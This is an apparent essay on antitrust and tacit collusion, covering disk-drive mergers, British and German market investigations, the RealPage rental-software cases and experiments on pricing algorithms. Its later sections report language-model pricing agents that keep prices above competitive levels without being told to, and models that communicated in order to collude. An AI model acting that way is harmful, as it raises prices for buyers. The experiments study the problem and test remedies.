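In 2011 five companies made nearly all the world's hard disk drives. Seagate wanted to buy Samsung's disk drive business, and Western Digital wanted to buy Hitachi's. China's Ministry of Commerce, which then reviewed mergers there, put their 2010 market shares at 33% for Seagate, 29% for Western Digital, 18% for Hitachi and 10% each for Toshiba and Samsung.

| Stage | Main shares | Index |
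|---|---|---|
| Before the mergers | 33, 29, 18, 10, 10 | 2,454 |
| After Seagate bought Samsung's business | 43, 29, 18, 10 | 3,114 |
| After both mergers | 47, 43, 10 | 4,158 |

The Seagate and Western Digital deals together left two firms of similar size selling a fairly standard product, with one much smaller rival. The European Commission reviewed the deals in order of notification. Seagate had notified one day earlier, so the Commission assessed its deal as if Hitachi would stay independent. It approved that deal without conditions in October 2011 because it found that neither coordination nor any other serious harm was likely. Desktop computer makers would still have three suppliers. A month later it allowed Western Digital's deal only if the company sold factory equipment and licensed technology for 3.5-inch drives, the size used in desktop computers. Its main worry was that computer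 makers, which like to buy from several suppliers, would otherwise have only Seagate and Western Digital.

The FTC also cleared Seagate's deal and required Western Digital to sell the desktop drive assets. It alleged that Western Digital's merger would make coordination between the two remaining suppliers more likely and give Western Digital more power to raise prices alone. Toshiba bought the assets, which gave desktop computer makers a third supplier again.

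China's ministry was the most worried about coordination. It considered drives interchangeable and the market transparent enough for manufacturers to predict one another's behaviour. Large computer makers bought drives through confidential quarterly bidding and split their orders among several suppliers, so the loss of any bidder mattered to competition. The ministry let both deals close but required the buyers to run the acquired businesses as separate competitors. Seagate had to wait at least one year, and Western Digital at least two, before asking to combine them. The ministry did not let Western Digital integrate most of Hitachi's business until October 2015.

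This remedy was strange because it required the managers of Western Digital's Hitachi subsidiary to compete against their owner's interest. Shareholders gained nothing when the subsidiary took an order away from the rest of the company. The remedy may have preserved an extra bidder for a while, but the sale to Toshiba was sounder because Toshiba kept the profit on any orders it won.

In October 2011 floods in Thailand put Western Digital's factories out of action, and drive prices soared. The shock affected the whole industry, but margins stayed high after the factories had recovered. Western Digital's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 19% in the year to mid-2011 to about 28% in the years to mid-2013 and mid-2014. Seagate's rose by a similar amount. The two firms may have been coordinating, but a firm that loses fewer customers to rivals will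 charge more even without coordinating, and both were also selling more of the expensive drives used in data centres. By 2020 Toshiba's share had grown to roughly a fifth, and flash storage had replaced disks in most laptops. Both developments suggest that the two firms could not keep competitors out, at least in computers.

In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2020), Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake studied how the hard disk drive industry consolidated from about a dozen makers to three. Their simulations suggest that authorities were roughly right to allow mergers until three firms remained and then stop. A stricter rule would have kept more competitors, but it would have weakened the incentive to enter and invest by making it harder for owners to sell a struggling firm. The model assumes that each firm chooses its output without coordinating, so it can't show whether three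 firms were few enough to coordinate.

### Market investigations in the United Kingdom

Merger control gives an authority no power over a market that became concentrated through growth, or through mergers it approved long ago. British law fills this gap through the Enterprise Act 2002, which lets the CMA open a market investigation if it reasonably suspects that some feature of a market restricts competition. The feature may be the market's structure or the conduct of sellers or customers, and it need not be illegal. A panel has 18 months, or 24 in special circumstances, to decide whether competition is restricted and, if so, what to do about it. It can order firms to change their terms or sell parts of their business, but it cannot fine them for past conduct. Firms can appeal, but the tribunal reviews only whether the decision was lawful and rational.

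The CMA and its predecessors have completed about two dozen such investigations, and few found tacit coordination. In the clearest case, the Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, found in January 2014 that the cement producers Lafarge Tarmac, Cemex and Hanson had been coordinating in Great Britain. Demand had collapsed after 2007, yet the producers' market shares had hardly changed and their margins had held up. They announced general price increases in letters to customers, from which rivals could learn as much as customers did. They also bought cement from one another, so a producer that lost a customer to a rival could recover the volume by changing how much it bought from that rival.

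Its remedies addressed the conditions that made coordination possible. Lafarge Tarmac had to sell a cement works so that another producer could enter. Producers could no longer send general letters, only notices specific to each customer, and industry figures on production and sales were published after a longer delay. None of these orders set a producer's prices or required it to ignore its rivals, so they avoided Turner's objection to making tacit coordination illegal. The sale of a plant is close to what Turner recommended.

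The CMA used the same power to examine whether household energy suppliers were coordinating through their announcements of price increases. Its inquiry ended in 2016 and did not find that they were. In 2011, however, the Competition Commission's inquiry into local buses found that operators in part of north-east England had stayed out of one another's areas.

### Germany's power to act without an infringement

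Germany adopted a similar power in November 2023, in Section 32f of its competition act. After a sector inquiry, the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority, can declare that competition is significantly and persistently disrupted. The statute names uniform or coordinated conduct as one possible cause. A disruption is persistent if it has existed continuously or repeatedly for three years and will probably not end within the next two. The authority must also expect its ordinary powers to be insufficient.

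Germany's competition authority can order firms to grant access to data or networks, change their contracts, or separate parts of their business. It can force a firm to sell assets only as a last resort, and only if the firm is dominant or the authority has designated it as being of paramount importance across markets. Three tacitly coordinating firms could in principle be collectively dominant, but the authority would have to prove it. This makes the German power weaker than the British one against an oligopoly like the one in cement.

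The Bundeskartellamt has been slow to use the power. It opened its first case, on wholesale fuel, in March 2025. Many contracts in that market tie prices to quotations from private reporting services. It had ordered no remedy by the end of that year. The European Commission considered asking for a comparable power in 2020, partly to address tacit collusion, but proposed the Digital Markets Act instead.

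### Efficient firms and wrong predictions

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that a market may be concentrated because its largest firms are better than their rivals. If so, breaking them up raises costs, and the prospect of a break-up discourages firms from succeeding. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, made a related objection to the draft EU guidelines in 2026. It wants authorities to use market shares and concentration only as "soft screens". It argues that convenient but inaccurate presumptions will lead authorities to block efficient deals and will discourage investment.

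Demsetz's point is much stronger against market investigations than against merger control. A firm that loses a merger case keeps everything it built and can still grow by winning customers. After a market investigation, Lafarge Tarmac had to sell a plant although it had broken no law. But part of the company's size came from a merger completed a year earlier, so the market's structure was not simply a reward for efficiency.

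Authorities can make mistakes in both merger control and market investigations. Suppose a merger would cut costs enough to lower prices by 1% if the remaining firms kept competing, but prices would rise by 8% if those firms began to coordinate. On average, buyers lose from the merger if the chance of coordination is above one in nine. No authority can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 20% chance, and the International Competition Network concedes that it is rarely possible to quantify firms' incentives to keep coordinating. But approving every uncertain merger produces errors too. The Department of Justice cleared the MillerCoors joint venture in 2008, and Miller and Weinberg's estimates suggest that beer drinkers paid higher prices for years afterwards because competition had weakened.

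Ordinary cartel law could not have helped those drinkers unless the brewers had made an agreement. The same is true of most coordination among three or four firms that can read one another's announcements. This gap seems large enough to justify some power to act without an infringement. The stronger objections are about which remedies to use. A ban on general price letters does producers little harm if the authority was wrong about coordination, and the authority can lift it. A forced sale is expensive and almost impossible to undo, so it should require much better evidence that the firms are coordinating and that milder measures would fail.

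## Pricing software

A market investigation can address high prices that firms did not agree on, and pricing software may make such prices more common. Rivals may buy the same supplier's program, which may pool their data or steer them towards similar prices. Alternatively, each firm may run its own program, and the programs may learn separately that undercutting rivals is unprofitable. Investigators who suspect a shared program can ask its supplier what it told each customer, but if the programs learned separately, there may be no communication between the firms to find.

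### Rivals with a common supplier

Many Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through an online booking system called E-TURAS. In August 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing that discounts on online bookings would be limited to 3%, and then changed the program to apply that limit. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined 30 agencies and the company that ran the system. Some agencies said they had never read the message.

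In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of an online booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a limit on their discounts. The European Court of Justice held that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies knew about it. A national court could presume that they did if other evidence supported this, provided each agency had a fair chance to show otherwise. An agency that knew about the limit and did nothing was presumed to have joined a concerted practice, because it knew that the same limit applied to its rivals. It could rebut this presumption by showing that it had objected to the administrator, reported the matter to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts.

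Most pricing programs recommend a separate price to each customer instead of announcing a common limit, so it is harder to tell what the customers have accepted. The most important American example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and eight states alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that its software used the data to advise competing landlords. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) reports that a RealPage executive, when asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rise in Nashville rents, replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly". But a software seller has reason to exaggerate what its product can do, and a rise in rents would not prove that landlords had agreed to it.

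Private data can help landlords coordinate by solving the problem Stigler described. A landlord with empty flats can't easily tell whether demand is weak or a rival has cut its rents, and recent data on the rival's leases would show which. But the same data can help a landlord respond to the market. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords with pricing software raised rents more than others in booms and cut them more in slumps. Where many landlords used the software, however, rents were higher even in buildings that didn't use it. They estimated the cost of reduced competition at about $25 a month per flat. In 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated it at $70, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

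RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to use competing landlords' private data when recommending a rent, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. It must also redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. The data-age limit is fairly strict compared with the old healthcare safety zone, which required exchanged data to be at least three months old.

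Renters had sued separately. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, their settlements with RealPage's landlord customers and other defendants created a fund of $359,925,000. It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved the agreement. The Council of Economic Advisers had estimated the cost to renters at $3.8 billion in 2023 alone, more than ten times the fund.

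A group of states is still pursuing its claims and rejects RealPage's argument that the company's federal settlement makes them moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia's own case was due to go to trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). With so many defendants settling, no court has yet decided after a trial whether the landlords broke the law.

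### When common use becomes an agreement

Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip brought a similar case, with much weaker facts, over pricing software the hotels had licensed from Cendyn. The trial judge dismissed the complaint, partly because the hotels had adopted the software at different times and could reject its recommendations. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and argued only that the licences, taken together, restrained trade.

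In *Gibson v. Cendyn* in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that competing hotels did not restrain trade by separately licensing the same pricing software. The licences did not require any hotel to follow the software's recommendations, and the guests who sued did not claim that it shared one hotel's confidential information with another. The guests had dropped their conspiracy claim, so the ruling does not prevent other plaintiffs from alleging that rivals used a program to carry out an agreement.

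Lawyers call such an agreement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The supplier is the hub and its contracts with each customer are the spokes, but US courts also require an agreement among the customers, called the rim. *Interstate Circuit* had this structure, because each film distributor could see that the cinema manager had sent the same demand to the others.

| Case | Role of rivals' private data | Freedom to charge another price | Result |
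|---|---|---|---|
| *Eturas* | None needed, because a message announced the limit | Yes, with extra steps | A concerted practice for agencies that knew and did not object |
| RealPage | Allegedly used in recommendations | Yes, but the program allegedly discouraged rent cuts | Settlements with no admission |
| *Cendyn* | No alleged sharing of confidential data | Yes | Complaint dismissed |

The freedom to reject a recommendation also matters economically. In the earlier three-firm output example, a program might advise each firm to make 2 units and earn 12. A firm that made 4 while the others followed the advice would earn 16. If the firms cared only about current profit, advice alone would not hold output down. But a firm that expected its rivals to retaliate might choose to follow the advice, so the right to reject it is not conclusive evidence of competition.

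Examining a supplier's code can also settle questions that are difficult to answer from prices. In October 2025 a California state court ruled for Yardi, another maker of rental software, after evidence indicated that its program did not use one client's confidential data to advise another.

### The California and New York laws

An amendment to California's antitrust statute, effective January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, including public data, to influence prices or other terms. The amendment forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommendations, even without a conspiracy among rivals. The hotels in *Cendyn* would probably not have broken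 this law, because they were free to reject the software's prices.

The change to California's pleading standard may prove more important. Plaintiffs suing under the state's antitrust statute need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. This standard applies whether or not the alleged conspiracy involves software. It is close to what the Ninth Circuit said federal law required when it revived the Flextronics suit, but the change makes it harder for a judge to require more.

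New York's law applies only to residential rents but goes further. Since 15 December 2025, it has forbidden landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of a program that collects and analyses prices or lease information from two or more landlords. The law applies even if the landlords have no separate agreement and the information is public. RealPage sued to block it in November 2025, arguing that it restricts lawful speech.

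New York's rule is easier to enforce than California's because it avoids most disputes about landlords' intent, but it may also prohibit some harmless advice. A program that used only advertised rents would give a landlord little information beyond what an employee could find online, whereas private data on signed leases shows the discounts rivals are giving. A ban limited to recent private data would address the larger danger while still allowing advice based on advertised rents.

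### How a program learns to punish

Neither law does much about firms whose programs learn separately. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether such programs would coordinate without being told to. They used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the last period and a column for every price it could charge now. Each cell estimates the profit, present and future, from choosing that price. After each period, the program updates the cell it has just tried:

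new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row).

Here δ is the discount factor, set at 0.95, and α is the learning rate, set at 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period and one now cuts its price to 1.62. Its profit this period rises from about 0.323 to 0.355. If the cut's stored value was 6.40 and the best value in the row for the new prices is 6.00, the updated value is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 6.35. Staying at 1.78 forever would be worth 6.46, so the program would learn to avoid the cut even though it raises profit at first.

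The programs sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. Customers could buy either product or neither. Two short-sighted firms would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both would charge about 1.92. Each program could choose among 15 prices covering slightly more than that range, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs sometimes picked a price at random to see what would happen. In the main experiment they did so about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% of the time after a million.

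To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated

Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN),

where π is a firm's average profit, πN is its profit under short-sighted competition and πM is its profit at the monopoly price. A Δ of 0 means competition and 1 means full coordination. Over 1,000 repetitions of the main experiment, Δ averaged 0.85. In this market πN is about 0.223 and πM about 0.337, so each firm earned about 0.320.

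### The forced price cut

High profits alone don't show that the programs coordinated, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. So once the programs' behavior had stabilized, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period and observed how the other responded.

When both programs had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other typically dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, regardless of the size of the cut. The program that had been forced to cut also charged a low price in that period, as if it had anticipated the response. Both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. The cut lowered the price-cutting firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

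The pricing program's responses to a rival's price cuts are good evidence of punishment. When the rival cut its price from 1.78 to 1.62, the program charged about 1.54, and prices then climbed back to 1.78. The first response would not be enough to prove punishment, because by the study's demand formula a short-sighted firm would also charge about 1.54. But short-sighted rivals would then have stayed near the competitive price. The program also went down to 1.54 after very small cuts, such as one from 1.78 to 1.74, when a short-sighted firm would have charged about 1.59.

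The programs also priced almost competitively when they had no memory and therefore could not punish. When the discount factor δ was reduced to 0.35, the profit gain Δ fell to 0.16. The theory of repeated games predicts both results. With three firms Δ was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, by contrast, groups of four people who could not talk barely raised prices. The markets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the programs clearly kept prices high without communicating, which people find difficult.

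### Too slow to matter?

The main practical objection is that the programs learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm, as *Artificial Collusion*, a critical analysis of Q-learning, argues. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* also objects that the experiments require competitors to use the same program and start at the same moment.

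A firm could train its pricing program on a simulated market before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained programs with new partners. Δ immediately fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. Δ then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level. Advance training would help, but the programs could still need months of real competition.

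A changing market was a more serious obstacle. When another firm entered and left at random, Δ fell below 0.60 and many price cuts became profitable. Both programs had found their best response to the other in fewer than a tenth of these repetitions, so some of the remaining profit probably came from poor learning rather than punishment. Other researchers have found that programs can end up with high prices by mistake if they explore too little, and may learn to compete if they also estimate what they would have earned at other prices. A regulator shouldn't assume from one experiment that every learning program will collude.

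### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market is harder to interpret, but it shows that the concern extends beyond simulations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by team members Clark and Ershov, they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to competitors, crude oil prices and the weather. They classified a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures occurred within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

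Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their profits. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted the software. This helps if head offices encouraged adoption for reasons unrelated to local conditions, but a brand could have changed other parts of its strategy at the same time.

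Adopting pricing software raised fuel stations' margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. They were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did, enough to turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 11. The lack of an effect at stations without local competitors suggests that the software did more than help stations understand their customers, since that would be expected to benefit a monopolist too. An earlier draft of the study estimated the two increases at 9% and 28%, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

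In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to match an increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment. Like punishment, it could deter price cuts, since a station that expects a rival to match its cut within minutes has little to gain from making one.

The study can't establish whether the stations' pricing programs learned separately. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems, so a shared supplier might explain some of the effect. Clark and Ershov propose a census of who uses each program, which would be an inexpensive way to find out.

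Programs can also raise prices without learning to punish rivals. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* studied five large online retailers of allergy medicines. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so daily and two weekly. The fastest retailers responded quickly to slower rivals' price changes, and the retailer that updated daily charged 10% more than the fastest one for the same products. A slow retailer has little reason to cut its price when it knows a faster one will respond to every cut. This is true even if each program follows a simple rule that its owner chose alone.

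### Language models as price setters

Large language models remove the need for long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 periods. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and wrote plans to read in the next period. They could not communicate, and their only instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

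The experiment compared two versions of those instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced much higher prices and nearly the full monopoly profit. When asked, agents given the first version confirmed that lower prices increase sales, so the second version added no new information about demand.

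One possible explanation comes from the agents' plans, which sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war, especially under the first version. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The next price rose by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. These changes are small, roughly 5% of the monopolist's markup, but they show that the plans influenced prices.

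Evidence of actual punishment was much weaker. Under the first version, when a competitor's price was 0.10 lower in one period, the agent's price was only about 0.01 lower in the next. Punishment that mild would rarely make undercutting unprofitable. The agents may have set prices to avoid price wars that their rival would not have started.

Fish and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. Its average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The problem therefore persisted with a more capable model, although these agents earned less than GPT-4 had under the first version of the instructions.

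Models that choose output instead of prices can also push prices above the competitive level, which is relevant to products such as memory chips. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models chose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. They produced less than the competitive level, and prices sometimes reached twice the competitive level. Their investment decisions, which depended less on their rivals, were closer to the best available choice. This is some evidence that the models were not simply bad at maximising profit.

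### Mixed models and unequal information

Those experiments mostly paired identical agents, whereas real competitors may use different models, data and instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these separately, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. In the January 2026 version of the study, prices ended up this far above the competitive level:

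| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that kept adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

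Unequal data weakened coordination, probably because an agent without access to a rival's past prices can't reliably respond to a price cut. This supports limits on data sharing like those in the RealPage settlement. Differences in model size had little effect, since the smaller model followed the larger one. Surprisingly, the percentage markup over the competitive price was higher with three agents than with two. This may partly be because the competitive price is lower in the larger market, so the same price represents a larger markup.

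A larger experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) suggests that which models are used can matter more than how varied they are. Lee ran markets of four agents using the cheapest current models from four providers, with minimal reasoning, and tested 11 combinations, each in 20 runs of 200 periods. Short-sighted firms in this market would charge 1.33 and a monopolist 2.05.

Δ was 0.79 when all four agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 0.24 with DeepSeek Flash. GPT-5 nano produced no extra profit, but only because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, which would hardly benefit buyers.

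Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini agents started high and tended to pull the others up, while Claude agents followed their rivals down. Only the market with one agent from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical agents. GPT agents made markets unstable, and no market with two or more of them settled.

In the mixed markets, Gemini agents raised the price but earned less than the DeepSeek and Claude agents, which charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, a Gemini agent responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. According to Lee, a firm whose rivals charged 2.05 could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. Retaliation this rare therefore leaves firms plenty of reason to undercut. The high prices seem to result more from the models' habits than from effective punishment.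 Stronger models with more time to reason might take advantage of this by undercutting, or they might learn to punish undercutting effectively.

### Two sellers with one adviser

Competitors may also get pricing advice from the same language model, so they share a supplier but still decide separately. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two such sellers. The language model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and its provider retrains it over time. The outcome depends on how closely the model's recommendations follow that tendency. Only competitive prices can last if this is below a certain threshold. Above the threshold, either competitive or high prices can last, depending on the model's initial tendency.

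A hypothetical example shows how a threshold can arise. Each day the model is equally likely to be biased towards a high price or a low one, and the advice each seller receives matches that bias with a given probability. If both sellers charge the high price, each earns 10, and if both charge the low price, each earns 6. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 12 and the other earns 2.

| Chance that advice follows the lean | Average profit after high-price advice | Average profit after low-price advice |
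|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 8.6 | 7.1 |

At 60%, when one seller is told to charge the high price, its rival is often told to charge the low one. At 90%, the two receive the same advice 82% of the time, so the high price appears to work well. A provider that retrained the model to repeat its more profitable advice would encourage low prices below about 83% and high prices above it. Neither seller has seen the other's data or promised anything, and either could earn more on a given day by ignoring advice to charge the high price.

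Businesses usually want consistent answers, so settings that make a model more reliable could also make it more collusive. Cao and Hu find that infrequent retraining adds to this risk, because each large batch of data averages out the chance events that might have pushed prices down. The finding is theoretical and assumes two sellers that depend on one model much more than most real firms do. But the harm it describes would probably be allowed under *Cendyn*, since competitors can buy the same service without sharing confidential data.

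### What existing law would do

If two firms independently buy separate programs that learn to keep prices high, they probably have not broken US or EU law. Managers may lawfully keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate if they cut them, and it would be odd to forbid the same reasoning in a program. In the EU, a case based only on parallel prices would usually fail because the programs could plausibly have learned to keep prices high independently.

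Firms can't avoid responsibility for an actual agreement by delegating it to software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing program much like an employee under the firm's control. If two firms' software agents messaged each other and settled on a price, a court would probably attribute the agreement to the firms, though the question is largely untested. It could soon matter. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models communicated with each other to collude.

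American prosecutors have also warned companies not to plead ignorance. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Merchants may find this advice hard to follow, because asking a model about the risk may not reveal it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude, it answered no, although agents based on the same family of models had kept prices high in their experiment.

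The Federal Trade Commission could challenge the use of a particular program as a facilitating practice, but *Ethyl* would require evidence such as an anticompetitive purpose, and most firms could say that the software saves labour. The British and German powers to act without finding an infringement are a better fit. A merger authority could also ask whether a deal would leave the remaining firms with more similar pricing programs or objectives, as Keppo and colleagues suggest.

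### Which new rules would help

The simplest proposals deal with shared data. US senator Amy Klobuchar's bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would presume an agreement when competitors use the same pricing algorithm and it relies on their private data. That would help plaintiffs in cases like the one against RealPage, but it would not apply to programs that learn from public prices. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested that if evidence of harm grew, the law might require firms to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and might hold the algorithms' suppliers liable too. Both ideas are more reasonable for a supplier that pools private data than for one that sells an ordinary language model to thousands of shops.

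Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a suspected program and test it in a simulated market. This partly answers Turner's objection to banning tacit coordination, since a court can order changes to code more precisely than it can order managers to ignore their rivals. However, competitive firms also match price cuts quickly, so a ban on matching would protect sellers from competition. An investigator would have to examine how prices became high and whether they return to that level after a forced cut. A program that adapts to its rivals may also behave differently in a simulated market than in the real one.

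Instructions not to collude look like a weak remedy. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the two-version experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs under the version that stressed profitability and in 29% under the other. A warning in the instructions reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied markets in which language models chose how much to produce. Lee reports that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion in those markets, but an external enforcement system did.

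Changing the agents' profits worked better. When Garra deducted expected damages that rose with the overcharge from their profits, prices fell close to the competitive level. This supports Posner's old argument that a large enough penalty deters tacit coordination. But the experimenter knew the competitive price exactly, while a court would have to estimate it. Letting another active seller enter at random reduced prices further, but an authority usually can't add a competitor to a market.

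Deshpande and Jacobson restored competitive prices by making the few largest firms choose the output that was best for them given their rivals' recent behaviour. This requirement is close to the order Turner thought no manager could obey. A program could follow such an order, but the authority would have to check the firm's estimates of cost and demand, and would then be close to regulating output directly.

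Most of these experiments also test remedies while the agents are still learning to coordinate. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that remedies may work differently once collusion has formed, which is when an authority is most likely to discover it. For now, the evidence best supports limits on sharing recent private data, and requiring firms to keep their programs' code, instructions and pricing records would cost fairly little. Justifying broader bans on independent pricing software would take better evidence from real markets, since the same programs can help firms cut prices when demand falls.

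## Artificial intelligence companies and the alleged agreement to slow down

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built many of the language models in those pricing experiments. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the three companies and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their models more slowly. The memory chip buyers had to infer what their suppliers had told one another, but the AI executives spoke publicly. The dispute is therefore about whether the executives' statements amount to an agreement, and whether rivals may jointly hold back a product they consider dangerous.

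### Similar subscriptions and falling costs

The market for leading AI models is about as concentrated as the DRAM market but much less stable. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 2,800. Two years earlier, OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. The leader would probably not have lost almost half its share if the companies had been protecting one another's sales. Entry costs billions of dollars, but xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which is now part of SpaceX, was selling one of the leading models within two years.

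Subscription prices have been much more alike. These are the monthly US prices at which each company launched its plans:

| Company | Standard plan | Most expensive plan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20 (February 2023) | $200 (December 2024) |
| Anthropic | $20 (September 2023) | $200 (April 2025) |
| Google | $19.99 (February 2024) | $249.99 (May 2025) |
| xAI | $30 (2025) | $300 (July 2025) |

OpenAI published a round price of $20, so Anthropic and Google could match it months later without talking to anyone. That price is an obvious focal point and may soften competition a little, but a company can charge $20 and still compete by offering a better model or allowing more use.

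The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Someone who still pays $20 a month probably gets far more for it than before, so matching subscription prices are very weak evidence of coordination.

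The falling cost doesn't prove that the companies compete hard, either. Suppose the cost of supplying a product falls 13-fold, from 40 to about 3, in a market where the price equals 100 minus total output. Competing firms would cut the price from 40 to 3, but a monopolist would cut it only from 70 to about 52. In that market, a 13-fold fall in price would rule out full coordination. But if buyers always responded to a 1% price increase by buying 2% less, a monopolist would charge twice its cost, and its price would fall 13-fold too. An economist would need to know the companies' margins to distinguish competition from coordination.

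The leading American companies' responses to outside competitors are better evidence of whether they have agreed to slow down. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. That June, OpenAI cut the price of its newer o3 model by 80%. The best Chinese open models are still some months behind the leading American ones, but they would catch up sooner if the American companies all slowed down.

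### From a staff statement to a lawsuit

Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought slowing AI was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. In June he asked for binding safety rules modelled on those for aircraft. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. By early September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI hoped for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had shared safety standards, according to a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus*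 (Sloan, 2026).

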